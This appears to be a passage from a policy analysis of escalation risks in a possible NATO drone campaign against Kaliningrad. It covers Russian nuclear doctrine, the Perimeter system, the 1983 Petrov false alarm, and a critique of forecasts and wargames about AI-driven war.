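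Posen's argument has not been tested in the kind of war he described, and it is weaker for Kaliningrad than for the Kola Peninsula. Russia has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed on submarines, on long-range missiles and at bomber bases, none of them in Kaliningrad, so it could lose every base there and still be able to destroy the United States. But strikes on Kaliningrad might destroy some shorter-range nuclear weapons and reduce Russia's warning of a missile attack, and Russian leaders would have to guess what NATO would do next.

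### Nuclear and dual-use systems within range

Each of the three areas named in NATO's reported plan contains a large Russian missile-warning radar and weapons that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia warns NATO a Kaliningrad blockade could prompt nuclear response* (2026) reports that nuclear-capable Iskander missiles are deployed in Kaliningrad. RMF24's *Ławrow zakpił ze strategii NATO* also lists S-400 air defences, Kalibr cruise missiles and Bastion coastal missiles there.

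| System | Role in nuclear war | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| Warning radars at Pionersky (Kaliningrad), Lekhtusi (near St Petersburg) and Hantsavichy (Belarus) | Detect incoming ballistic missiles | Well established |
| Iskander launchers | Can fire nuclear missiles | Certain for the launchers, but nobody outside knows whether warheads are nearby |
| Kalibr and Bastion missiles | May have nuclear versions | Likely for Kalibr, doubtful for Bastion |
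| S-400 air defences | Protect bases and radars, and may have nuclear interceptors | Certain for the protection, disputed for the interceptors |
| Command posts | May pass orders to nuclear units | Little public evidence |

The biggest unknown is whether Russia keeps nuclear warheads in Kaliningrad. In 2018 the Federation of American Scientists published satellite pictures of Russia renovating a nuclear storage site there, but the pictures could not show whether the site held any warheads. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking Moscow and Minsk's claim that Russia moved nuclear weapons to Belarus in 2023.

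No published account says that NATO would attack the warning radars, and NATO would gain little by doing so. The radars are enormous buildings at known locations, so they are easy to avoid. The Iskanders are a much harder problem because NATO would want to destroy the launchers early, before conventional missiles could hit the port of Klaipėda or a brigade in the Suwałki Gap, but a drone's camera can't show whether a missile carries a conventional or nuclear warhead. If Russia began moving nuclear warheads towards the launchers as a warning, NATO would have an even stronger reason to strike.

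### The doctrine of November 2024

Putin signed Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), separates the risks that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter from the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. Several of these conditions could apply to NATO's plan.

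| Condition for possible nuclear use | How NATO's reported plan might meet it |
|---|---|
| Reliable data that a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed Russia's border | NATO wants to saturate Russian air defences with cheap drones |
| Reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies | NATO might fire ATACMS, which are ballistic missiles with conventional warheads |
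| Enemy action against important sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | NATO might destroy a command post that also serves nuclear forces |
| Conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | NATO's strikes might look like preparation for seizing Kaliningrad |

The clause on massed air attacks was new in 2024. It explicitly covers drones, whether a person or software is steering them, but sets no minimum number. The threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack also changed. The 2020 doctrine referred to a threat to "the very existence of the state", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes. Russia could survive the loss of Kaliningrad, but the loss would clearly affect its territorial integrity.

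The doctrine permits but does not require nuclear use under these conditions. The president makes the decision, and the doctrine describes nuclear use as "an extreme and compelled measure". It also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles, so the terms "massive" and "critical" are probably vague on purpose.

### The warning over Kaliningrad

Russia and NATO argued about Kaliningrad for months before September 2026. In May the Lithuanian foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said that NATO should show it could break into the "fortress". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, warned of dire consequences but claimed that NATO had almost no ability to break in, according to the Egyptian site El Balad. In mid-August NATO held an air exercise. Military sources cited in Pro TV's *Rusia avertizează NATO* said it was intended to show that NATO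 could control the exclave if Russia attacked an ally. NATO thinks this exercise was the main reason for the letter that followed.

In a diplomatic note seen by Reuters and reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Sends Nuclear Warning to NATO as Tensions Rise in the Baltic* (2026), Russia wrote that it would be ready to use its entire arsenal, "including nuclear weapons", if NATO countries made any attempt to isolate Kaliningrad. It also raised the possibility of strikes on "decision-making centers" in NATO countries from the start of a conflict. NATO replied in writing that its exercises and activities did not threaten Russian territory, and urged Moscow to stop its increasingly reckless behaviour towards the allies.

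The note went further than the doctrine, which lists isolating part of Russia's territory as a risk but not as a condition for nuclear use. On 1 October Putin named a narrower trigger, a direct attack on Russia, in Kaliningrad or elsewhere. He said the question of using all its weapons would then "inevitably and immediately be on the agenda" (The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026)). This is a serious threat, but it does not commit Russia to using those weapons.

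Russian officials have shown much more interest in EFDI's possible targets than in its automation. When General Donahue presented the concept in July 2025, he said NATO could take down Kaliningrad's defences from the ground faster than ever before. Leonid Slutsky, a senior Russian member of parliament, replied that an attack on Kaliningrad would be an attack on Russia, and pointed to Russia's nuclear doctrine. After Grynkewich's speech in October 2026, the chairman of NATO's Military Committee denied that NATO intended to blockade the exclave. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, asked what plans NATO was developing in that case, and promised a "destructive response" to any attack, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow warned Poland of a destructive response for Kaliningrad*.

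RMF24 attributes Moscow's fear of an offensive to a few loose remarks and a television series about a war game, but leaves out a NATO general's public boast and a real exercise. However, the Russian allegations of 3 December appeared alongside a supposed transcript of a call between the French and British leaders, and Xinhua's *Russia warns against blockade of Kaliningrad region* (2026) points out that nobody has authenticated it. Some of the fear has a basis and some may be invented, and NATO cannot easily tell which parts Putin believes.

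### Perimeter

Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, is a system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Most public knowledge of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear communications, and the American analyst Bruce Blair. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system.
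2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether communications with the General Staff still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the communications are dead, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly.

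In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty. Some Russian press accounts claim that it can work without the officers, but this is less certain. According to Yarynich, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Nobody outside Russia's nuclear forces knows how later upgrades have changed the system.

Perimeter, as Yarynich and Blair describe it, is a 1980s system that acts on fixed conditions and has nothing resembling modern AI. If they are right, it can't start a nuclear war over Kaliningrad, because it responds only after nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Yarynich thought it made war less likely, since a leader confident of retaliation could wait for confirmation before acting on a doubtful warning.

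NATO's plan could still make Perimeter more dangerous. If the Kremlin expected strikes on its command posts, it would have more reason to activate the system. Strikes that cut communications might also satisfy one of Perimeter's conditions for passing on launch authority. A single nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, might then be enough to give that authority to the officers in the bunker.

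The secrecy also makes Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, useful for threats. Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked it in a public quarrel with President Trump in July 2025. In response, Trump announced that he was moving two submarines.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Sunlight on clouds caused the computer to report one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a surprise attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

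Stanislav Petrov judged the 1983 warning of five American missiles to be false partly by considering what an American attack would have to achieve, which the satellites could not measure. Engineers could write this rule into software, but only if they thought of it before the alarm.

Petrov's case is weaker evidence for keeping humans in control than many retellings suggest. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. He later said he had been only about half sure it was false. Known cases are also a biased sample, because if an officer's mistake had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to study it.

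The Soviet Union and the United States were not at war in 1983, so Petrov could reasonably think that a small attack made no sense. A Russian officer who saw five missiles approaching the Pionersky radar during a NATO campaign against Kaliningrad would not have that reason for doubt. He would also have less time, because a ballistic missile fired from 150 kilometres away would arrive in about three minutes, whereas the missiles that Petrov's system reported would have taken almost half an hour.

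### What automation adds

NATO would have reason to attack Kaliningrad without any AI, but automation would let it hit more targets at once. Suppose NATO plans to strike 300 targets that its analysts have cleared as having no nuclear role, and each clearance has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Hitting all 300 in one night would produce three mistakes on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Spreading the strikes evenly over ten nights would produce the same average total, but the chance of a mistake on the first night would be only 26 per cent. If one occurred, Moscow could protest and NATO could check the remaining targets before continuing, which a one-night campaign would leave no time to do.

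A slower campaign would also give Russia nine more days to fire missiles from Kaliningrad at allied ports. NATO's planners therefore want speed. Rosenberg told Manea that the data network should "help us decide and operate faster than the adversary". This makes sense for destroying missile launchers, but NATO also needs Russia's leaders, whom it hopes to outpace, to believe that its aims are limited.

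Large numbers of drones would also make NATO's intentions harder to read. Decoys, scouts and armed drones may look alike on radar, and a Russian officer watching several hundred objects cross the border might not know which ones threatened nuclear forces. If NATO paused its attacks to show restraint, drones that missed the order could keep attacking. Moscow might also miss the pause, because NATO would have destroyed some of the radars and communications needed to detect it. Grynkewich promised that "Enemy commanders will be unable to control their forces", according to UA.News. If that included an Iskander brigade's commander, neither side could be sure that the brigade would obey an order from Moscow to hold fire.

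Attacks by uncrewed weapons can also be hard to attribute. TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry addresses Europe’s plans to blockade Kaliningrad Region* (2026) reports the ministry's allegation that the blockade would rely on Ukrainian drones and drone boats. Moscow could therefore blame NATO for an attack that Ukraine had planned alone. Under its nuclear doctrine, Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

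Automation could reduce some dangers. A drone doesn't get angry or tired, so if its navigation is accurate, it may avoid a no-strike area around the Pionersky radar more reliably than a pilot working from memory. But mobile launchers can't be protected this way if nobody knows where they are.

Putin seems to accept part of the case for human control. According to Fakti.bg, he said in the same speech on 1 October that algorithms would take on more military tasks but people must make the final decisions. Under that rule, a person would remain in charge of a nuclear launch but could still act on a false impression created by hundreds of drones.

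### Whether Russia is bluffing

Many Western officials and analysts regard the nuclear threats as coercion. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* describes the 2024 doctrine as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, and argues that the lower declared threshold did not make nuclear use in that war more likely. Rutte does not consider a Russian nuclear attack on the Baltic states a real risk, according to Știrile ProTV.

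The war in Ukraine supports this view. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a missile-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Ukrainian troops invaded the Kursk region that August and held part of it for months. In March 2025 Russia said it had shot down 337 drones in one night, which many people would call a massed attack. That June, Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web hit nuclear-capable bombers. At least some of these attacks arguably met the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons after any of them.

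The threat in the note about isolating Kaliningrad is also hard to take literally. If Russia invaded Lithuania, trains crossing the country to Kaliningrad would stop on the first day, and NATO warships would soon threaten the sea route. Russia would then have to use nuclear weapons almost at once to carry out the threat. The actual threshold is probably much higher, and Putin may not know what it is.

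However, Ukraine could not defeat Russia's armed forces outright, and NATO might be able to. In October Putin described NATO as "twice our size" and Russia's weapons as its competitive advantage. PISM says the doctrine reflects the weakening of Russia's conventional forces. That weakness gives Moscow a reason to bluff before a war, but also to use nuclear weapons if it is losing one. Officials also disagree about the September note. One NATO diplomat called it just another attempt at intimidation, while a senior European defence official considered it serious and unlike anything since the Cold War, according to Newsbeast.

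According to Mint, NATO's limited aims are partly meant to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. These aims would reassure Moscow most if Russian leaders believed that Russia would still hold Kaliningrad after the war. NATO could promise not to occupy it, which would be more specific than calling itself a defensive alliance. But NATO would have to keep that promise despite the anger that would follow a Russian missile attack on Vilnius or Warsaw.

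A Russian nuclear response to the first few strikes therefore looks unlikely. The danger would be greater if NATO's attacks continued for days, a warning radar stopped working and Russia seemed about to lose the exclave. It would then be hard to distinguish inadvertent escalation, as Posen describes it, from deliberate nuclear use to avoid defeat, because the Kremlin would be worried about both its nuclear forces and losing the war.

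### Hotlines, advance notice and excluded targets

Washington and Moscow have had a direct communications link since 1963. A 1971 agreement requires each to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. They later added centres that exchange notices of missile launches. Russia used this channel in November 2024 to notify the United States about 30 minutes before it fired its new Oreshnik ballistic missile at Ukraine, so that the launch would not be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

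A hotline would help if a stray drone hit a warning radar, because NATO could admit the error within minutes. It would help less after a planned attack on an Iskander launcher, because there would be no misunderstanding to correct. Russian leaders might also suspect that a reassuring message was meant to delay their response.

Advance notice of when or where an attack will come can let the target escape, because a mobile launcher can drive away in minutes. NATO could give other kinds of notice with little military disadvantage. For example, it could tell Moscow in peacetime which of its missiles never carry nuclear warheads, or announce at the start of a campaign that it will not fire ballistic missiles beyond a certain line. Russia could check by radar whether NATO was keeping to that line, as long as its radars still worked.

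The most promising remedy for the warning radars is to exclude them from targeting. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite fighting several times in that period. NATO could declare the radars at Pionersky, Lekhtusi and Hantsavichy off-limits without giving up much militarily. Russia might then protect air defences by placing them beside the radars, and NATO would have to decide whether destroying a few launchers mattered more than preserving Russia's ability to see that no nuclear missiles were coming.

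NATO could not exclude the Iskanders on the same terms, since they might be the weapons stopping its reinforcements. It could wait to attack them until Russia had fired missiles from Kaliningrad at allied territory or ships. That would give Moscow a reason to keep Kaliningrad out of the fighting, but the first Russian salvo might sink a ferry carrying an allied battalion.

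## How far the forecasts can be trusted

Forecasts of an AI-run war that leaders cannot control depend on four claims: that NATO and Russia go to war, that both sides field autonomous weapons at scale, that people lose control of the fighting, and that the war escalates as a result. Because all four must be true, the whole forecast can be unlikely even if each claim is plausible.

### Multiplying the four claims

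The table gives each claim an invented probability for the period to the end of 2030. Multiplying 0.05, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 gives 0.003, or three in a thousand. The last two columns change one number at a time and keep the others fixed.

| Claim | Probability | Changed to | New joint figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia go to war | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| Both sides field autonomy at scale | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
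| Leaders lose control of the fighting | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| The war escalates as a result | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0054 |

Each number is conditional on the claims before it. The 0.2 is the chance that leaders lose control if both sides fight a war with autonomous weapons at scale, not the overall chance that they lose control before 2031. If the war began next spring, 0.6 would be far too high for the second claim, because neither side has autonomous weapons at that scale yet.

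If a war did break out, the joint probability would be 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, twenty times as high. This figure is more useful to the officials who write the drones' rules, because the rules will matter most in a war.

Small disagreements over the individual estimates also multiply. Estimates of 0.01, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2 give 0.00003, while 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.072, about 2,400 times as high. It would be hard to prove either set unreasonable. The calculation is still useful because two people who disagree can use it to find which claim they disagree about. But it covers only one route to disaster. Leaders could also lose control of a war with few autonomous weapons, or a clash between machines could start the war.

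### Who expects a Russian attack, and when

Most official forecasts of a Russian attack give a date by which Russia could attack. Russia Matters' *Would Russia Attack NATO and, If So, When?* lists 25 estimates that Western governments, officials and experts had made by June 2025, and separates capability from intention. Forecasters most often named 2028, 2029 or 2030 as the year Russia would be able to attack, and 2027 or 2028 as the year it might want to.

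In a keynote speech in Berlin, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte (2025) said that Russia "could be ready to use military force against NATO within five years". Rosenberg's estimate of about two years also concerns capability, and it counts from when the fighting in Ukraine stops. Much of the remaining difference between the forecasts comes from the size of the attack they consider. Daily Sabah reports that Lithuanian intelligence thinks Russia would need six to ten years to prepare a large-scale attack on NATO but only one or two for a limited operation.

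People who assess how likely a Russian attack is, and not just how soon Russia could launch one, are mostly less alarmed. Grynkewich said in Warsaw that war was neither imminent nor inevitable, and that NATO was unlikely to be taken by surprise (Antena 3). In June he had told the Financial Times that Russia would not risk attacking the Baltic states because it knew it would lose, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia will not risk attacking Baltic states, NATO general says* (2026). Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, said in September that he saw no Russian buildup near the border and doubted that a direct attack was coming, according to an AP report carried by the Greek site Enikos. Rice, writing for the Atlantic Council the same month, also thought an attack unlikely.

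The Belfer Center judged in February 2026 that Russia would likely escalate its sabotage and similar pressure within three years, ending in a limited military incursion. In the shortest estimate, some Europeans thought an attack could come within 12 months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that nra.lv's *Krievija soļa attālumā no kara ar NATO* (2026) relayed in June.

Rinkēvičs was talking about a direct attack and the Belfer Center about a small one, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found no build-up near the Baltic states like the one before the 2022 invasion, but noted that a small incursion would not need one (Polskie Radio). The lack of a build-up is therefore good evidence against an invasion but weak evidence against a raid. Defence24 lists some signs that should raise the estimated risk, including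 heavy equipment moving into Belarus and large reinforcements for Kaliningrad.

American intelligence officials reportedly believe Putin may test NATO at some point between this autumn and 2029, with anything from a cyberattack to a small incursion. They consider a limited ground attack unlikely but increasingly possible over time, according to Daitzman, in *From Drones to Limited Incursions*. Ålander (2026), in *To Escalate Or Not To Escalate*, points out that this assessment will probably prove correct because so many events would fit it.

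Forecasting platforms at least make people commit to a number, a date and a definition. The RAND Forecasting Initiative combines many people's estimates into a consensus. On Manifold, traders bet play money on questions such as *Will Russia attack Baltic states (Lithuania, Latvia or Estonia) by 2030?* and *By when will Russia attack, fight or substantially intrude*. The second market has only about a dozen participants. A comment on the first quotes a figure from Metaculus, another platform.

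| Event | Probability | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades a particular Baltic state before April 2027 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 2 to 3 per cent | December 2025 |
| Russia annexes part of a Baltic country by 2035 (Metaculus) | 4 per cent | 2025 or earlier |
| Russia fires rockets at a Baltic state or sends troops in by the end of 2030 (Manifold) | 32 per cent, then 18 per cent | August and October 2025 |
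| Russia attacks or substantially intrudes into any NATO country before 2030 (Manifold) | 26 per cent | March 2026 |

The probabilities differ partly because the questions cover different events. One rocket fired at Latvia would make the answer to the third question yes, but not the answers to the first two. The market with some 60 traders fell from 32 to 18 per cent in about two months, which suggests that a few people can move the price a long way. On the RAND platform, the chance that Russia invades at least one of the three states must lie between 3 per cent, the highest single figure, and 8 per cent, the sum of all three.

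One forecaster there, ctsats, gave each country 1 per cent. The same forecaster checked a press claim that German officials expected Russia to be ready and willing to attack in 2029, but could not find it in the article linked as its source. All the figures predate the incidents of autumn 2026, so current forecasts may be higher. A 5 per cent chance of a real war by the end of 2030 is defensible, but so are 2 and 15 per cent.

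### Stories and teaching games

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters who were asked about a break combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it about three times the probability that others gave to a break for any reason, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Detailed scenarios of a future war can mislead readers in the same way.

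*Omega* (Husain and Cole, 2019) is a scenario written for the Atlantic Council, which labelled it a short story. It is set in the early 2020s, when Russia switches on an AI system that links its air defences, artillery and drones. Rockets release small drones over a Ukrainian forest, and the drones divide the ground between them and search it. A Polish soldier's whole team is dead eleven seconds after he sends a video of the drones to his headquarters.

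Parts of this came true. Small drones hunt soldiers in Ukrainian woods, and both armies search for radio signals to find targets. But the army that invaded in 2022 had nothing like Omega, and its columns stalled on the roads to Kyiv. The story is most useful on the problem of warning. Its American general is furious that nobody warned of Omega, and an analyst explains that satellites can photograph hardware but not code. Real intelligence services could have the same difficulty, but a story cannot show how likely that is.

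Scenarios can also seem better supported than they are when different authors repeat them. Hooker (2026), in *Putin's next move?*, notes that his scenarios also appear in best-selling books by the scholar Carlo Masala and the retired British general Richard Shirreff. This overlap would support the scenarios only if each author had reached them independently. Hooker considers a Russian occupation of Svalbard, a Norwegian Arctic archipelago, the most likely scenario because it would carry the lowest risk for Moscow. That inference is doubtful, since the safest option may also gain Moscow the least.

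A scenario is more useful when it includes arithmetic that readers can check. Brookings estimates how many mobile mines would close the approach to Riga. The water there is about 40 miles wide, so one mine per mile makes a line of 40, and several lines would take 200 to 500 mines, costing no more than several hundred million dollars. Russia could probably afford such a minefield if the technology worked, but readers can't tell from this estimate whether Russia will build one.

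The University of Oxford announced a teaching game called Operation TITAN FORGE, describing it as "a rehearsal for the wars to come". In the game, AI systems act "faster than human command can comprehend" and human supervision starts to fail. Players can practise deciding when to take back control, but they cannot test whether control would be lost, because the organisers wrote that loss into the scenario.

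### What a professional wargame can prove

Professional wargames are better evidence, because experienced people try to beat each other and often do something the designers had not expected. The games are a good way to find problems, such as the aid convoy in the German game, but a poor way to estimate probabilities.

The referee's influence is one reason to be cautious about forecasts from wargames. Epstein draws on Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on wargame validity for the Military Operations Research Society. Downes-Martin calls the referee the "dominant player", because whoever rules on each move controls what everyone else sees happen. He also thinks the players' reasons are more valuable than their decisions. His working group warned of games that look valid but mislead the official who relies on them.

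Epstein's own experiment shows that a total can barely change even when individual rulings do. A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successful actions changed by only eight. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI referees changed how often it appeared. The exercise was not about war, but a minister who reads that a brigade was lost in a wargame could reasonably ask how many rulings produced the loss.

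A war game's starting assumptions can also decide its outcome. Lithuania's military chief of staff objected that the German game left out the intelligence warnings his country would have received, according to Press.lv's *15 000 солдат хватит Путину, чтобы захватить Балтию?*.

Most large games are also run only once. If leaders lost control of the fighting in a single game, the true rate of such losses could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the game copied the war perfectly. If they lost control in all of ten independent games, the lower limit would rise to about 74 per cent. That limit would be misleading if all ten games shared a mistaken assumption.

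### Simulations, analogies and battlefield data

Researchers can run a computer simulation 10,000 times, which reduces the effect of chance but not of wrong assumptions. If each real engagement provokes an average of 0.8 more and the programmer enters 1.5, nearly every large clash in the simulation will keep growing, while real clashes would die out. Simulations are most useful for finding which assumption most affects the result. The experiments with language models did this by showing that one added instruction more than halved the escalation score.

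Analogies such as the 2010 flash crash and the *Vincennes* show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened. They seldom show how often it happens, because writers choose cases where something went wrong, and estimating a rate requires counting the uneventful days too. The 2003 Patriot figures come closest to giving a rate, because they cover all coalition flights and not just the accidents.

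Battlefield data from Ukraine is the best evidence on the second claim, that armies will use autonomous systems in large numbers. It shows which drones work under jamming and what they cost. But it doesn't cover a clash between two highly automated armies, and it cannot show how 32 allied governments would behave under attack. There is no direct evidence for the third claim, that leaders would lose control.

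### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, many forecasters underestimated Russia's willingness to invade Ukraine, and many overestimated its army. The analyst Anton Zemlyanyi recalls in UNN's *A Test for NATO and a “Small Victory”* that many people in the West and in Ukraine did not expect an invasion because it did not seem logical. American intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade, but many Western officials still misjudged how its army would perform. They expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Russian forces withdrew from the area after about five weeks.

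John Foreman, Britain's defence attaché in Moscow until 2022, says in The Irish Times' *How worried should we be about a Russian military attack?* (2026) that people did not want to believe in an invasion in 2022 and are too ready to believe in one now. He expects Russia to need ten years after the war in Ukraine to rebuild its army and economy fully. However, sceptics can repeat the mistake of 2022. The Wilson Center may be right that the risks and costs of a Baltic incursion "grossly outweigh" Moscow's prospects for military gains, but a similar calculation would have ruled out the attack on Ukraine.

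Warnings of a Russian attack on the Baltic states have a longer record. RAND's *How NATO Could Accidentally Trigger a War with Russia* (2017) noted that even the analysts who gave these warnings thought an attack unlikely but still wanted more troops in place. None has happened in the nine years since, but this is only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of nine years without an attack would still have been 63 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if the risk had been 1 per cent a year.

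A few dated statements in the Russia Matters list can now be checked. In January 2024 the Lithuanian general Valdemaras Rupšys called a war between Russia and NATO extremely unlikely that year or the next, and he was right. In December 2023 Jacek Siewiera, then head of Poland's National Security Bureau, said that NATO's eastern members had three years to prepare if they wanted to avoid war. That period ends in December 2026. There has been no war so far, but that does not prove him wrong, because those countries did prepare, and their preparation may have prevented one.

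Predictions about autonomous weapons have often been too early. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the army missed it by a wide margin. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. According to press reports, it had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

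A 2015 open letter by AI researchers was more accurate in saying that autonomous weapons were years away, not decades, and could become as common as Kalashnikov rifles. Cheap armed drones did become that common in Ukraine, but most still have human pilots. Forecasters have tended to overestimate armies' willingness to remove human operators and underestimate what cheap drones could do with people still flying them. This record is a reason to lower the 0.6 in the chain, though AI has improved faster than even Scharre expected, and a war would make armies less cautious.

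### Who gains from a frightening forecast

Nearly everyone who makes these forecasts has something to gain from them. Rutte asked for more defence spending in the speech where he gave his five-year warning. Russia Matters observes that repeated public warnings are clearly meant to build support for that spending. Rosenberg told Manea that EFDI gives allies something to spend their growing defence budgets on, and the army invites companies to its training areas and buys the equipment that performs best. Planners and manufacturers therefore both benefit if the Russian threat looks large and drones look like the answer.

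Campaigners against autonomous weapons also benefit from frightening predictions, because fear of losing control strengthens the case for a treaty. Sceptics have policies to promote as well. Mamedov (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, which favours American military restraint, calls the threat of a Russian invasion limited and wants Washington to press Baltic leaders to moderate their policies. Grynkewich has a reason to sound confident, since part of his job is to convince Moscow that it would lose.

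Forecasters with an interest in what they predict may still be right. A company that sells drones may understand them better than its critics do, and a general who wants more money may really be short of ammunition. But if someone would make the same statement whether or not it was true, the statement alone is little evidence. Russian assurances are an extreme case. Days before the 2022 invasion, Russia's defence minister reportedly told his British counterpart that Russia had no plans to invade.

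Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Rosenberg promotes uncrewed systems but says that ground robots are poor at taking territory. Latvia's president doubts that an attack is coming, which weakens his country's case for hosting the allied troops it wants, but he also has an interest in reassuring anxious voters.
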